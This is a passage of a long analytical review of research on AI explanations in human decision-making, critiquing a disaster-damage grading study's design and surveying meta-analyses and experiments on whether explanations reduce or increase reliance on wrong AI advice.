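When the AI's grade was wrong, the four strategies had different effects on accuracy between stages 2 and 5 (p = 0.001). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance alone. In pairwise tests, the causal story had a better effect on accuracy than the before-and-after comparison (p = 0.008), the extent of damage to the building (p = 0.035) and damage across the scene (p = 0.001). The other three strategies did not differ significantly. Accuracy fell with all three, as people changed right answers to agree with the AI.

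Agreement with the wrong grade showed a similar but less clear pattern. The change in agreement for causal stories differed significantly from the change for comparisons (p = 0.041) and for descriptions of the scene (p = 0.002), but did not differ significantly from the change for explanations about the extent of damage (p = 0.140).

With the causal story, accuracy rose steeply between stages 3 and 4, when the written notes appeared. One participant graded the damage correctly, switched to the AI's wrong grade, then switched back after reading the notes. This person disagreed with the AI's reasoning, "but it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct". Another started with the same wrong grade as the AI and wrote that the AI had "validated and reinforced" it, but changed to the correct grade once the detailed explanations appeared.

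The researchers think people are better at finding faults in causal arguments than in other kinds. They cite research suggesting that people tend to reason in terms of causes, even in problems that call for statistics. On this account, readers recognise a bad causal argument and take it as a sign that the grade is bad too.

When the grade was right but the mark was in the wrong place, causal stories did worse than two of the other strategies. The share of people whose pin was on the damaged building changed differently across strategies between stages 2 and 5 (p = 0.01). The change was worse with causal stories than with comparisons or the extent of damage (both p = 0.019), but not significantly different from the change with descriptions of the scene (p = 0.275). Most of the fall in this share came at stage 3, when the marks appeared. Several people moved their pins, and confidence went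 up.

When the AI's grade was right, Morrison and colleagues report no significant difference between strategies in how accurately people graded or how much they relied on the AI's grade. Before-and-after comparisons came closest to how people explain grades themselves, since most people in the first study had used them, but they had no significant effect on decisions in any scenario. Of the fifteen people who saw a comparison when the grade and the mark were both right, four said it matched their own thinking.

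Participants generally found explanations most helpful when both the grade and the mark were right. This is reassuring about their judgement but of little practical use, because people need help least in those cases.

### One house for each explanation

The design required an answer from the first study for every combination of strategy and scenario. Few answers were suitable, so the researchers used only one image pair per combination, and the pair usually differed between strategies.

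| Scenario | Causal story (A) | Before and after (B) | Extent of damage (D) | Whole scene (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right grade, right place | Hurricane Florence 22 | Socal Fire 193 | Hurricane Michael 530 | Hurricane Florence 104 |
| Right grade, partly right place | Hurricane Florence 22 | Hurricane Michael 530 | Hurricane Florence 22 | Midwest Flooding 96 |
| Right grade, wrong place | Hurricane Florence 22 | Mexico Earthquake 8 | Midwest Flooding 96 | Hurricane Michael 530 |
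| Wrong grade | Santa Rosa Wildfire 246 | Hurricane Florence 147 | Midwest Flooding 429 | Midwest Flooding 76 |

Psychologists call what is missing here stimulus sampling. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl discuss experiments that use one example to represent a whole category, such as one man and one woman to test whether men are more persuasive. The effect of the category then can't be separated from the effect of whatever is peculiar to the example. They argue that the functional sample size of such an experiment is one, however many people take part.

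Their best illustration concerns children as trial witnesses. Some experiments had found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found that jurors believed children more. Most had used one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age than between ages. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the experiments with one child and one adult had shown only whether that child was more convincing than that adult.

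Wells and Windschitl suggest restating a result with the example's name in place of the category's. The result here then becomes that people corrected a wrong grade for Santa Rosa Wildfire 246 more readily than one for Midwest Flooding 429. This is hardly surprising. In the first study, people graded the two wildfire pairs more accurately than any others, because the buildings had burnt to the ground. Midwest Flooding 429 was one of the two hardest pairs. It showed several structures, only one of them damaged, and none of the 60 people marked the damaged one correctly.

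Both the extent-of-damage explanation and the whole-scene explanation were also paired with a flood. The scale barely separates minor from major flood damage, so a flood rating is much easier to dispute than the rating of a house that has burnt to the ground.

Explanations for wrong grades were probably also worse on easy images. Each wrong grade and its explanation came from someone in the first study who had made that mistake. Few people are likely to have misgraded the wildfire house, and those who did may have been careless or confused, which would have affected what they wrote. On a hard image, even a sensible person can make a mistake and give a reasonable explanation for it. The paper describes a quality check on the written notes only for right grades, so the procedure would not have corrected for this difference. The causal story shown with a wrong grade on an obvious case may simply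 have been poorly written.

The strongest pairwise result, between the causal story and the scene description, has another problem. Both explanations came with a wrong grade, but only the causal story's mark was on the damaged building. A third of the people who saw the scene description came to agree with its misplaced mark. Readers of the causal story were looking at the right building when they decided that the AI had misjudged it.

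Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess the strategies independently of the image pairs, and they call for a larger study that shows all four strategies on the same image. Two strategies shared an image within a scenario only once, when the causal story and the extent of damage were both shown with Hurricane Florence 22 in a scenario marked partly right. They report no significant differences in accuracy for that scenario. But the grade there was right, so the comparison can't show whether causal stories help people reject a wrong grade.

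More advanced statistics would not solve this. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that analyses that ignore variation between stimuli are substantially biased, and recommends models that estimate variation between people and between stimuli together. But such a model needs several images per strategy, because with only one it cannot separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the image.

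*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalyzes an experiment to show how much results can vary from one stimulus to the next. In the original experiment, students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. Overall, the pose seemed to make no difference for Black partners, whom students chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But it had a significant effect for about half of the individuals pictured, in one direction for some and the opposite direction for others. Students chose one man 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% in the expansive one. An experimenter who had used only photographs of him would have reported a very large effect of posing.

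Simonsohn argues that consistency of results across stimuli matters most, and that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be enough. The causal story accompanied a wrong grade for only one house, the wildfire house, so there is no way to check whether a second house would have produced the same result.

### The choice of starting point

Because the images differed in difficulty, Morrison and colleagues compared changes between stages instead of absolute levels. If 90% of people grade one house correctly at first and 30% another, subtracting the earlier figure from the later one removes that initial difference. They concede that this may not be enough. For instance, if nearly everyone is right from the beginning, accuracy has little room to rise, and a real benefit stays hidden.

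The paper presents this as a way to miss effects, but it can also create them. In a hypothetical example, fifteen people judge an easy house with a causal story, fifteen others judge a hard house with a description of the extent of damage, and the AI's grade is wrong both times.

| People with the right grade, of 15 | Easy house, causal story | Hard house, extent of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, unaided | 13 | 3 |
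| Stage 2, after the AI's wrong grade | 8 | 3 |
| Stage 5, after the full explanation | 12 | 2 |
| Change from stage 2 | +4 | −1 |
| Change from stage 1 | −1 | −1 |

Measured from stage 1, the two explanations leave people equally worse off than if they had never seen the AI. The causal story looks far better when measured from stage 2, but by then the AI's grade had made five people doubt something they could see for themselves, and four of them later returned to their right answer. On the hard house, hardly anyone had a right answer to return to.

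The study's appendix reports the tests for both starting points. Each number below is the p-value for a difference among the four strategies.

| Scenario | Grade: from stage 2 | Grade: from stage 1 | Pin: from stage 2 | Pin: from stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right grade, right place | 0.511 | 0.005 | 0.289 | 0.30 |
| Right grade, partly right place | 0.089 | 0.24 | 0.400 | 0.40 |
| Right grade, wrong place | 0.456 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
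| Wrong grade | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.273 | 0.31 |

Both main results depend on measuring change from stage 2. When change is measured from the unaided answer instead, the strategies did not differ significantly in accuracy under a wrong grade (0.67) or in pin placement under a wrong mark (0.50).

Stage 2 is still a reasonable baseline because the researchers wanted to know what an explanation adds to a grade that the person has already seen. Using stage 1 as the baseline shows whether the grade and explanation together leave people better or worse off than working alone, which is closer to an analyst's situation if she sees both at once. The p-value of 0.67 does not prove that the strategies were equally good, because with fifteen people per strategy, the experiment could only have detected large differences.

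The first row of the table weakens the defence more. When the grade and the mark were both right, the change in accuracy differed between strategies when measured from stage 1 (0.005) but not from stage 2 (0.511). Much of the difference must therefore have arisen between stages 1 and 2, when people had seen the AI's grade but no explanation, so the strategies can't have caused that part. The most likely cause is that a right grade could improve people's answers more for some of the four houses than for others, although chance differences between the groups may have contributed. Subtracting the earlier figure removes differences in how many people start out right, but not differences in how readily they change their answers, which P₅ − P₂ picks up.

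One result holds from both starting points. Measured from stage 1 as well, the change in agreement with the AI's wrong grade differed across strategies (0.026), because the causal story and the description of the scene differed (0.023). Agreement can change while accuracy doesn't, since there are four grades and a person may move from one wrong grade to another. But only one of these two explanations marked the damaged building, so the result is weak support for the causal story itself.

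The appendix also seems to contain a copying error. When the AI's grade is right, agreeing with the AI is the same as being right, so the tests for agreement and accuracy must give identical results. They do in stage 1, but in stage 2 the values printed for agreement in the three scenarios where the AI's grade was right are 0.005, 0.24 and 0.46, while those for accuracy are 0.511, 0.089 and 0.456. The printed agreement values are exactly the stage 1 values for accuracy. If they were correct, they would contradict the statement that strategies made no difference to reliance when the AI was right. But someone probably pasted the wrong column, in which case the statement stands.

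The appendix lists 32 p-values of this kind, for four measures, four scenarios and two starting points. A strict correction for 32 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0016. The result for accuracy under a wrong grade meets that threshold, but the result for pins under a wrong mark (0.01) does not. The correction is stricter than necessary because many of the tests overlap, but it does suggest that the finding about misplaced marks is the more fragile of the two. The small p-value for the wrong grade makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a difference between an easy house and three other houses would also produce one.

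### Marks that appear before the story

The choice of images also complicates the finding about misplaced marks. In that scenario, the before-and-after comparison went with Mexico Earthquake 8, the other pair for which nobody in the first study had marked the damaged building correctly. If hardly anyone in the second study had a pin on the right building at stage 2, few people could move it off. The causal story went with Hurricane Florence 22, where at least some people had found the damage and so could move their pins away from it. A difference between the two was likely even if neither explanation influenced anybody.

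The extent-of-damage explanation was paired with Midwest Flooding 96. This objection applies less clearly there, because at least one person in the first study had marked part of the damaged building. The comparison is still between one hurricane-damaged house and one flooded house. The appendix also describes the changes in pin accuracy in this scenario as very small, which fits poorly with the sharp drop that the main text reports for the causal story.

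If the causal story had persuaded people to accept the AI's misplaced mark, their pins should have moved to it. Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference between strategies in how far pins came to agree with the AI's mark (p = 0.836). More pins moved off the damaged building with the causal story, but the data do not show that more of them moved to the AI's mark. The causal story did not stand out in the comments either. Four of its fifteen readers remarked that the AI had marked nothing meaningful, the same number as for the comparison and the extent of damage.

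A more basic difficulty is that pins moved at stage 3, when participants had seen the marks but none of the text, so a causal story could not yet have persuaded them. The researchers notice this and suggest that people who explain damage causally also draw different marks, perhaps around the supposed cause. For example, someone who thinks a flood damaged a house may circle the water, and a reader who sees the circle may put her pin there. That's plausible, but the effect would then come from what the marks covered, and the study didn't compare different kinds of marks on the same photograph.

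The design allows a cleaner comparison than the one the paper reports. The causal story was paired with Hurricane Florence 22 in all three scenarios with a right grade, so three groups of fifteen saw the same house and grade with a right, partly right or wrong mark. If pin accuracy fell only in the group with the wrong mark, that would be decent evidence that the mark misled people about that house. The appendix has no test of this, and even a clear result would not show whether a wrong mark from another strategy would have misled them just as much.

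### What remains as a hypothesis

Citations of the study tend to leave these problems out. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the finding that causal explanations help people recognise when an AI is wrong, and does not mention the images. In their own experiment, 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students well, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. Written reasoning made people more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong, and less likely to when it was right. Among the professional tutors, for example, adding reasoning to the bare label raised the error rate from 66% to 75% when the advice was wrong, and lowered it from 21% to 16% when the advice was right. The reasoning was not specifically causal, so this doesn't refute Morrison and colleagues, but it does show that when people judge many cases, written reasons can make advice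 more persuasive whether it is right or wrong.

The part of the main result that survives is the idea that a causal claim gives the reader something to check. For example, "A flood damaged this house" implies water or mud on the house and the ground around it. A reader who looks and finds neither has a new reason to doubt the grade. The participant who rejected the AI's reasoning and returned to the right grade behaved as this idea predicts, and so did the group, whose accuracy rose when the written notes appeared. The rise can't be due to a change of image, because those fifteen people were looking at the same photographs throughout, but it could still be due to a second look at an obvious case.

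Whether an explanation is causal may not matter, though. "Approximately half of the building was collapsed" is also easy to check, and it bears more directly on the grade. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports the broader idea that explanations help when they make an AI's mistakes easy to see. In one of its experiments, an AI's proposed route through a maze sometimes went over a wall. People followed the wrong advice less when the explanation highlighted the crossing in blue than when it broke off after the crossing. The explanation that worked was not causal, though the groups were small, with 15 and 16 people.

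An explanation may also help because it is unconvincing. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) compared human and machine explanations of a language model's answers. Participants found explanations from an automatic attribution method less helpful than human ones, yet performed best with them. According to the paper, more convincing explanations would have led more people to accept wrong answers. The causal story about the wildfire house may have worked for the same reason. If so, the finding would apply to weak arguments for obviously wrong grades, and a fluent causal story for a subtly wrong grade could well make decisions worse.

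The second hypothesis, that a misplaced mark is especially persuasive as part of a causal story, has less support. Its most defensible version is that a mark around a supposed cause, such as floodwater, can draw a reader's attention away from the damaged building even before she reads why the mark is there. An analyst could then give the right grade but have the wrong idea of where the damage is. Morrison and colleagues worry that such a person would learn to associate the wrong features with the grade and repeat the mistake on later images, but their participants saw only four houses each, too few to test this.

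## Do explanations improve decisions across studies?

In most experiments, people decide better with AI advice than without it, but adding an explanation changes their overall accuracy very little. The evidence for explanations often looks stronger than it is because researchers compare people who had both advice and an explanation with people who had neither.

### Three comparisons

Let H be the average performance of people working alone, A that of the AI alone, T that of people who see the AI's advice, and E that of people who see the advice with an explanation.

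| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| With AI against people alone | T − H or E − H | Whether the AI helps people |
| With AI against the better of the two | T − max(H, A) or E − max(H, A) | Complementary performance |
| Explained advice against plain advice | E − T | What the explanation adds |

Only E − T isolates the explanation's effect. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) measured all four quantities in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They had 300 crowd workers judge 50 profiles each. Half the workers judged whether people in US census data had a high income. The other half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system. A third of the participants had no AI help, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a rule explaining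 it. The rule listed a few facts about the person that were enough to determine the prediction regardless of the other facts.

On the census profiles, people who saw the prediction and the rule were more accurate than people without AI (p < 0.001). People who saw only the prediction were also more accurate than those without AI (p < 0.01), and the two groups with AI did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). The researchers point out that without the prediction-only group, they could easily have concluded that explanations improve decisions. On the defendants, the three groups did not differ significantly.

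Hardly anyone achieved complementary performance. Of the 200 people who worked with an AI, 14 were more accurate than the AI. Ten of those 14 had seen no explanations, and the other four had seen them.

The same confusion runs through earlier research. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected eight experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one experiment, on deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

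### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis needs a common unit to combine experiments that measure different things. The meta-analyses discussed here use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and will repeat the process as new papers appear. A conventional meta-analysis by the same three researchers, published in 2024, covered 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI.

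| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two sets of experiments hardly overlap, so their agreement is informative. People do better with AI than without it, but on average the pair does worse than whichever of them is better alone. The 2026 figure for the second comparison is less certain than the figure for the first because only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. Results also vary enormously between experiments, so neither average is much use for predicting what will happen in a particular hospital or newsroom.

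The automated analysis may also contain errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI system from a different developer matched 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and the differences were over papers it could not open.

People's gain over working alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002), which seems to favour explanations. But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may differ from the rest in many other ways. For example, they may differ in whether the AI was better than the people at the task, which Vaccaro and colleagues found was the best predictor of the gain. Suppose the gain is always 0.8 with a strong AI and 0.2 with a weak one, and explanations have no effect.

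| | Experiments with a strong AI | Experiments with a weak AI | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Without explanations | 2 | 8 | 0.32 |

The average gain is then twice as large with explanations only because researchers happened to add them to the stronger systems, and a low p-value doesn't rule this out.

Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature of the experiments in a separate regression, did not correct for the number of tests, and present the findings as hypotheses for future experiments. The association with explanations holds only for the gain over people alone, whereas dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons.

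A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled experiments on E − T and found no effect of explanations over AI predictions alone. It was published before most people had used a chatbot, so it covers highlights, feature weights and similar explanations far better than fluent written ones.

### Feedback on outcomes

Participants in these experiments rarely find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback. Only ten papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

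Feedback on whether the AI's advice was right could matter a great deal for explanations. A person who sees a heatmap over the wrong part of an image learns little from it unless she also finds out that the advice was wrong. With feedback, she could learn over time that odd-looking heatmaps go with errors. Berger and colleagues found a pattern that fits this idea when they compared people using AI with people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

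| | Number of effects | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

The gap between the two rows is large, but no experiment in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The comparison is again between experiments, with only 24 effects on one side and an interval that includes zero. Berger and colleagues added the features considered in the 2024 meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, which rules out the simplest alternative causes. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

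Some evidence already suggests that feedback isn't enough to make explanations useful. Alufaisan and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both assigned explanations at random and told participants after every answer whether it was right. Participants who saw explanations still did no better than those who didn't. Fifty cases may have been too few, or the explanations may have contained no pattern worth learning. Other experiments with feedback may have done well for different reasons, such as a better match in skill between people and AI.

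Even if feedback helps, many workplaces can't provide it quickly. An analyst who grades satellite images may wait weeks for a report from the ground. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning.

### Experiments that isolate the explanation

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments to give explanations a fair chance to help. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because if the AI is much better, the best strategy is to copy it and an explanation can add little. The experiments had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. People earned bonuses for passing accuracy thresholds, and in the review tasks they could not reach these by copying the AI.

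Participants who had an AI's help all saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw explanations. For reviews, these highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. One version highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer, and another also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. An "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers also tested explanations that one of them had written or selected by hand, in case the automatic ones were poor.

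| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People with answer, confidence and highlights | 88% |

People and the AI together did beat either alone, which is rare in this literature, but they did so without explanations. Adding highlights had no measurable effect (p = 0.24), and the same was true of explanations for book reviews and logic questions. People were about as accurate with the better, hand-made explanations. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the overall figures hide these opposite effects.

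A confidence score is a demanding baseline for explanations, because it already gives people a reason to doubt some answers. Explanations might have shown a benefit over the AI's answer alone. But most models can easily produce a confidence score, so the baseline is a sensible one for designers considering something more elaborate.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same opposite effects when a language model wrote the explanations. In the experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged twelve images, and the AI was right on ten of them. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Each of three other groups also saw either a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a model that can read images. The figures below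 are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with judging without AI.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order of the four groups is the same in every column. Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as expected if explanations mainly made the advice more persuasive. The overall differences between the groups are not significant, but the gap between right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations than with the plain answer (p = 0.035).

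Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. On average, the physicians gained 25.8 points with the AI's prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), although HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone.

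Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. This is hard to judge because the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, which left little room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. Each physician also saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. Medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which gives the conclusion some support.

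Other medical experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations add anything for experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not significant.

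The best counterexample is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (p = 0.013). The benefit was unrelated to their self-reported experience. The same dermatologists took part in both phases, so practice may have contributed if the explanations came second. In an earlier study of the same kind of system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust and confidence, but the small rise in accuracy was not significant.

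The designers modeled these explanations on the ones dermatologists give, which may be why they worked better than a generic heatmap. But only one of the two results was significant, so the evidence is modest.

### Brain scans with marked evidence

An experiment on head scans is among the most favourable to explanations, but its best-known figure does not measure whether explanations improve decisions. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 clinicians to look for bleeding inside the skull. Each read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

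*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy. A clinician who is right on 80% of cases alone has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 1.84 raises accuracy to about 88%. That is a substantial gain, but it compares correct, annotated AI advice with no AI. It therefore includes any benefit from the prediction itself and leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong.

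Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding, but did not save reading time. These benefits are plausible because a clinician who has missed a small bleed can look at the marked spot and see it.

Their main conclusion is that rejecting right advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. That result depends partly on the study's design. According to Yesil, the AI was right on 80% of the cases, so clinicians had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. Under-reliance could therefore do more total damage even if clinicians handled each piece of wrong advice worse than each piece of right advice.

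### Why the results differ

The share of wrong advice affects the answer directly. Let w be that share, a the accuracy that an explanation adds when the advice is right, and b the accuracy that it costs when the advice is wrong. The overall effect of the explanation is

(1 − w) × a − w × b.

In the mole experiment, people gained more from a correct AI answer when it came with a written explanation than when it came alone (13.4 points against 8.6), but they also lost more from a wrong one (21.1 points against 14.6). If people reacted the same way at any error rate, the explanation's overall effect would change with the AI's error rate as follows.

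| Share of wrong advice | Effect of the written explanation |
|---|---|
| None | +4.8 points |
| 2 in 12, as in the experiment | +2.9 points |
| 42% | about zero |
| Half | −0.9 points |

The same explanation could therefore look helpful, useless or harmful depending on how many AI errors the researchers included. The last rows are only rough guides, because people would probably become more wary if the AI were wrong half the time. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from an experiment that, like the first row, used only correct advice. With no errors to catch, anything that makes people follow the AI more will raise their accuracy.

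At the other extreme, researchers can deliberately bias the AI's advice. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on AI readings of urological images, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became significantly less accurate when the AI was biased, for example against elderly or obese patients.

How much people gain or lose by deferring more to an AI depends on their skill relative to the AI's. When the AI is far better, deferring more raises accuracy, as it did for the analyst who saw explanation X, and the improvement is attributed to the persuasive explanation. When the two are equally good, as in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, the gains and losses can nearly cancel. Experiments with a very strong AI therefore provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong.

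How easily people can spot the AI's errors by themselves also matters. When the AI was wrong in the book-review task, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing the confidence score alone, whereas explanations lowered accuracy in such cases with beer reviews and logic questions. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on reviews that most people judged correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed obvious errors early and relied on the AI less from then on. Participants in this task also reported ignoring the AI more often than those in the other tasks did.

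The kind of material may matter for a similar reason. Alufaisan and colleagues noticed that the earlier experiments in which explanations helped had used hotel reviews and photographs of food, whereas those that found no benefit had used tables of facts about defendants, borrowers, houses or incomes. A reader can check a claim about churros by looking at the photograph, but can't check a prediction that a 24-year-old with two prior offences will reoffend by looking at the profile, because it doesn't contain the answer. Annotations on a brain scan can also be checked by looking. So can heatmaps on a mole, but these hardly helped lay people, since looking at the marked spot is of little use to someone who doesn't know what melanoma looks like.

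### When the outcome is fairness

Explanations might improve the fairness of decisions as well as their accuracy. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people in the United States to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles were adapted from COMPAS records. Participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was towards one ethnic group and which facts in the profiles contributed to that bias.

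The AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts explaining them. The researchers did this to keep the advice balanced across groups, but it also meant that neither the advice nor the charts contained useful information about the candidates, so accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.

Daish and colleagues measured fairness as the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for African-American and for white candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 points to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between male and female candidates fell similarly, although the charts were about ethnicity. The researchers conclude that fairness explanations made people's decisions fairer.

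However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. With 8 decisions, there are four candidates in each ethnic group, so one mistake changes the gap by 25 points. Because the gap ignores direction, random mistakes keep its average above zero, and that average shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The last column below gives the average gap for someone who treats both groups identically and is right 60% of the time.

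| | Decisions | Observed gap by ethnicity | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | about 14 |

In every condition, the observed gap is no larger than chance would produce. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers were a problem, although Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation before the experiment and found them harmless. The data don't show that there was any bias, or that the charts reduced it.

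A second result has a similar weakness. The share of parole denials that were right rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with the AI and 63% with the charts, and the last increase was significant (p = 0.029). But half of the candidates had reoffended, so someone who denied parole at random would be right in half of the denials. Participants deciding alone had an overall accuracy of 60%, so their average of 45% on denials suggests that something other than judgement affected the figure. A participant with only eight decisions may deny parole once or twice, or never. If they never deny it, the share is undefined and the result depends on how the researchers counted that person. Giving every condition the same number of decisions would have avoided both problems.

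## Why do people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation?

An analyst may accept a wrong damage grade after reading the explanation because she had no way to check the grade, because she could have checked it but didn't bother, or because the explanation convinced her. If she couldn't check the grade, she needs a different kind of explanation. If she didn't bother, she needs a quicker check or more at stake. If the explanation convinced her, she might have made a better decision without it.

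Following wrong advice isn't always a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applicants with identical records. An AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. Under the usual measures, following the AI counts as over-reliance for the applicant who defaults and as appropriate reliance for the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge whether the person follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. The cases that need explaining are those in which people accept wrong advice they could have caught.

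### Whether the reader can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer, and that verifying must take less effort than solving the problem. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either search the maze herself or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the route, she can confirm the answer by checking that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. This takes time only in proportion to the route's length, while finding a route can mean trying many dead ends.

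A heatmap on the analyst's photograph, by contrast, leaves her with the task she started with. Suppose the AI has graded a house "major damage" and the heatmap covers one corner of the roof. The analyst still has to judge how much of that corner has gone and whether that makes the damage minor or major.

A heatmap can sometimes expose a mistake. For example, a radiologist should doubt a lung-cancer model's diagnosis if the model based it on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such clues seldom help. First, an AI often makes mistakes for credible reasons, so a heatmap may highlight the damaged roof even when the AI's damage grade is wrong. Second, an AI can be right for an absurd reason, so a reader who notices the absurdity still doesn't know the answer and has to do the whole task herself.

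Whether an explanation helps people check advice depends more on the question than on the explanation's format. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from the highlighted words "born in Ulm" in a reliable biography. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to show that the reviewer liked the film, because the review may call it terrible in the last line.

Some explanations don't let people fully check the AI's answer. If the AI draws a route through a maze that crosses a wall, its answer could still be right, because another route may exist. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. A valid route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so they expect people to be able to verify the answer only if they see routes to all three. They haven't tested this, but the same should apply to damage grades,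 where the analyst needs to know why the grade is "major" rather than "minor".

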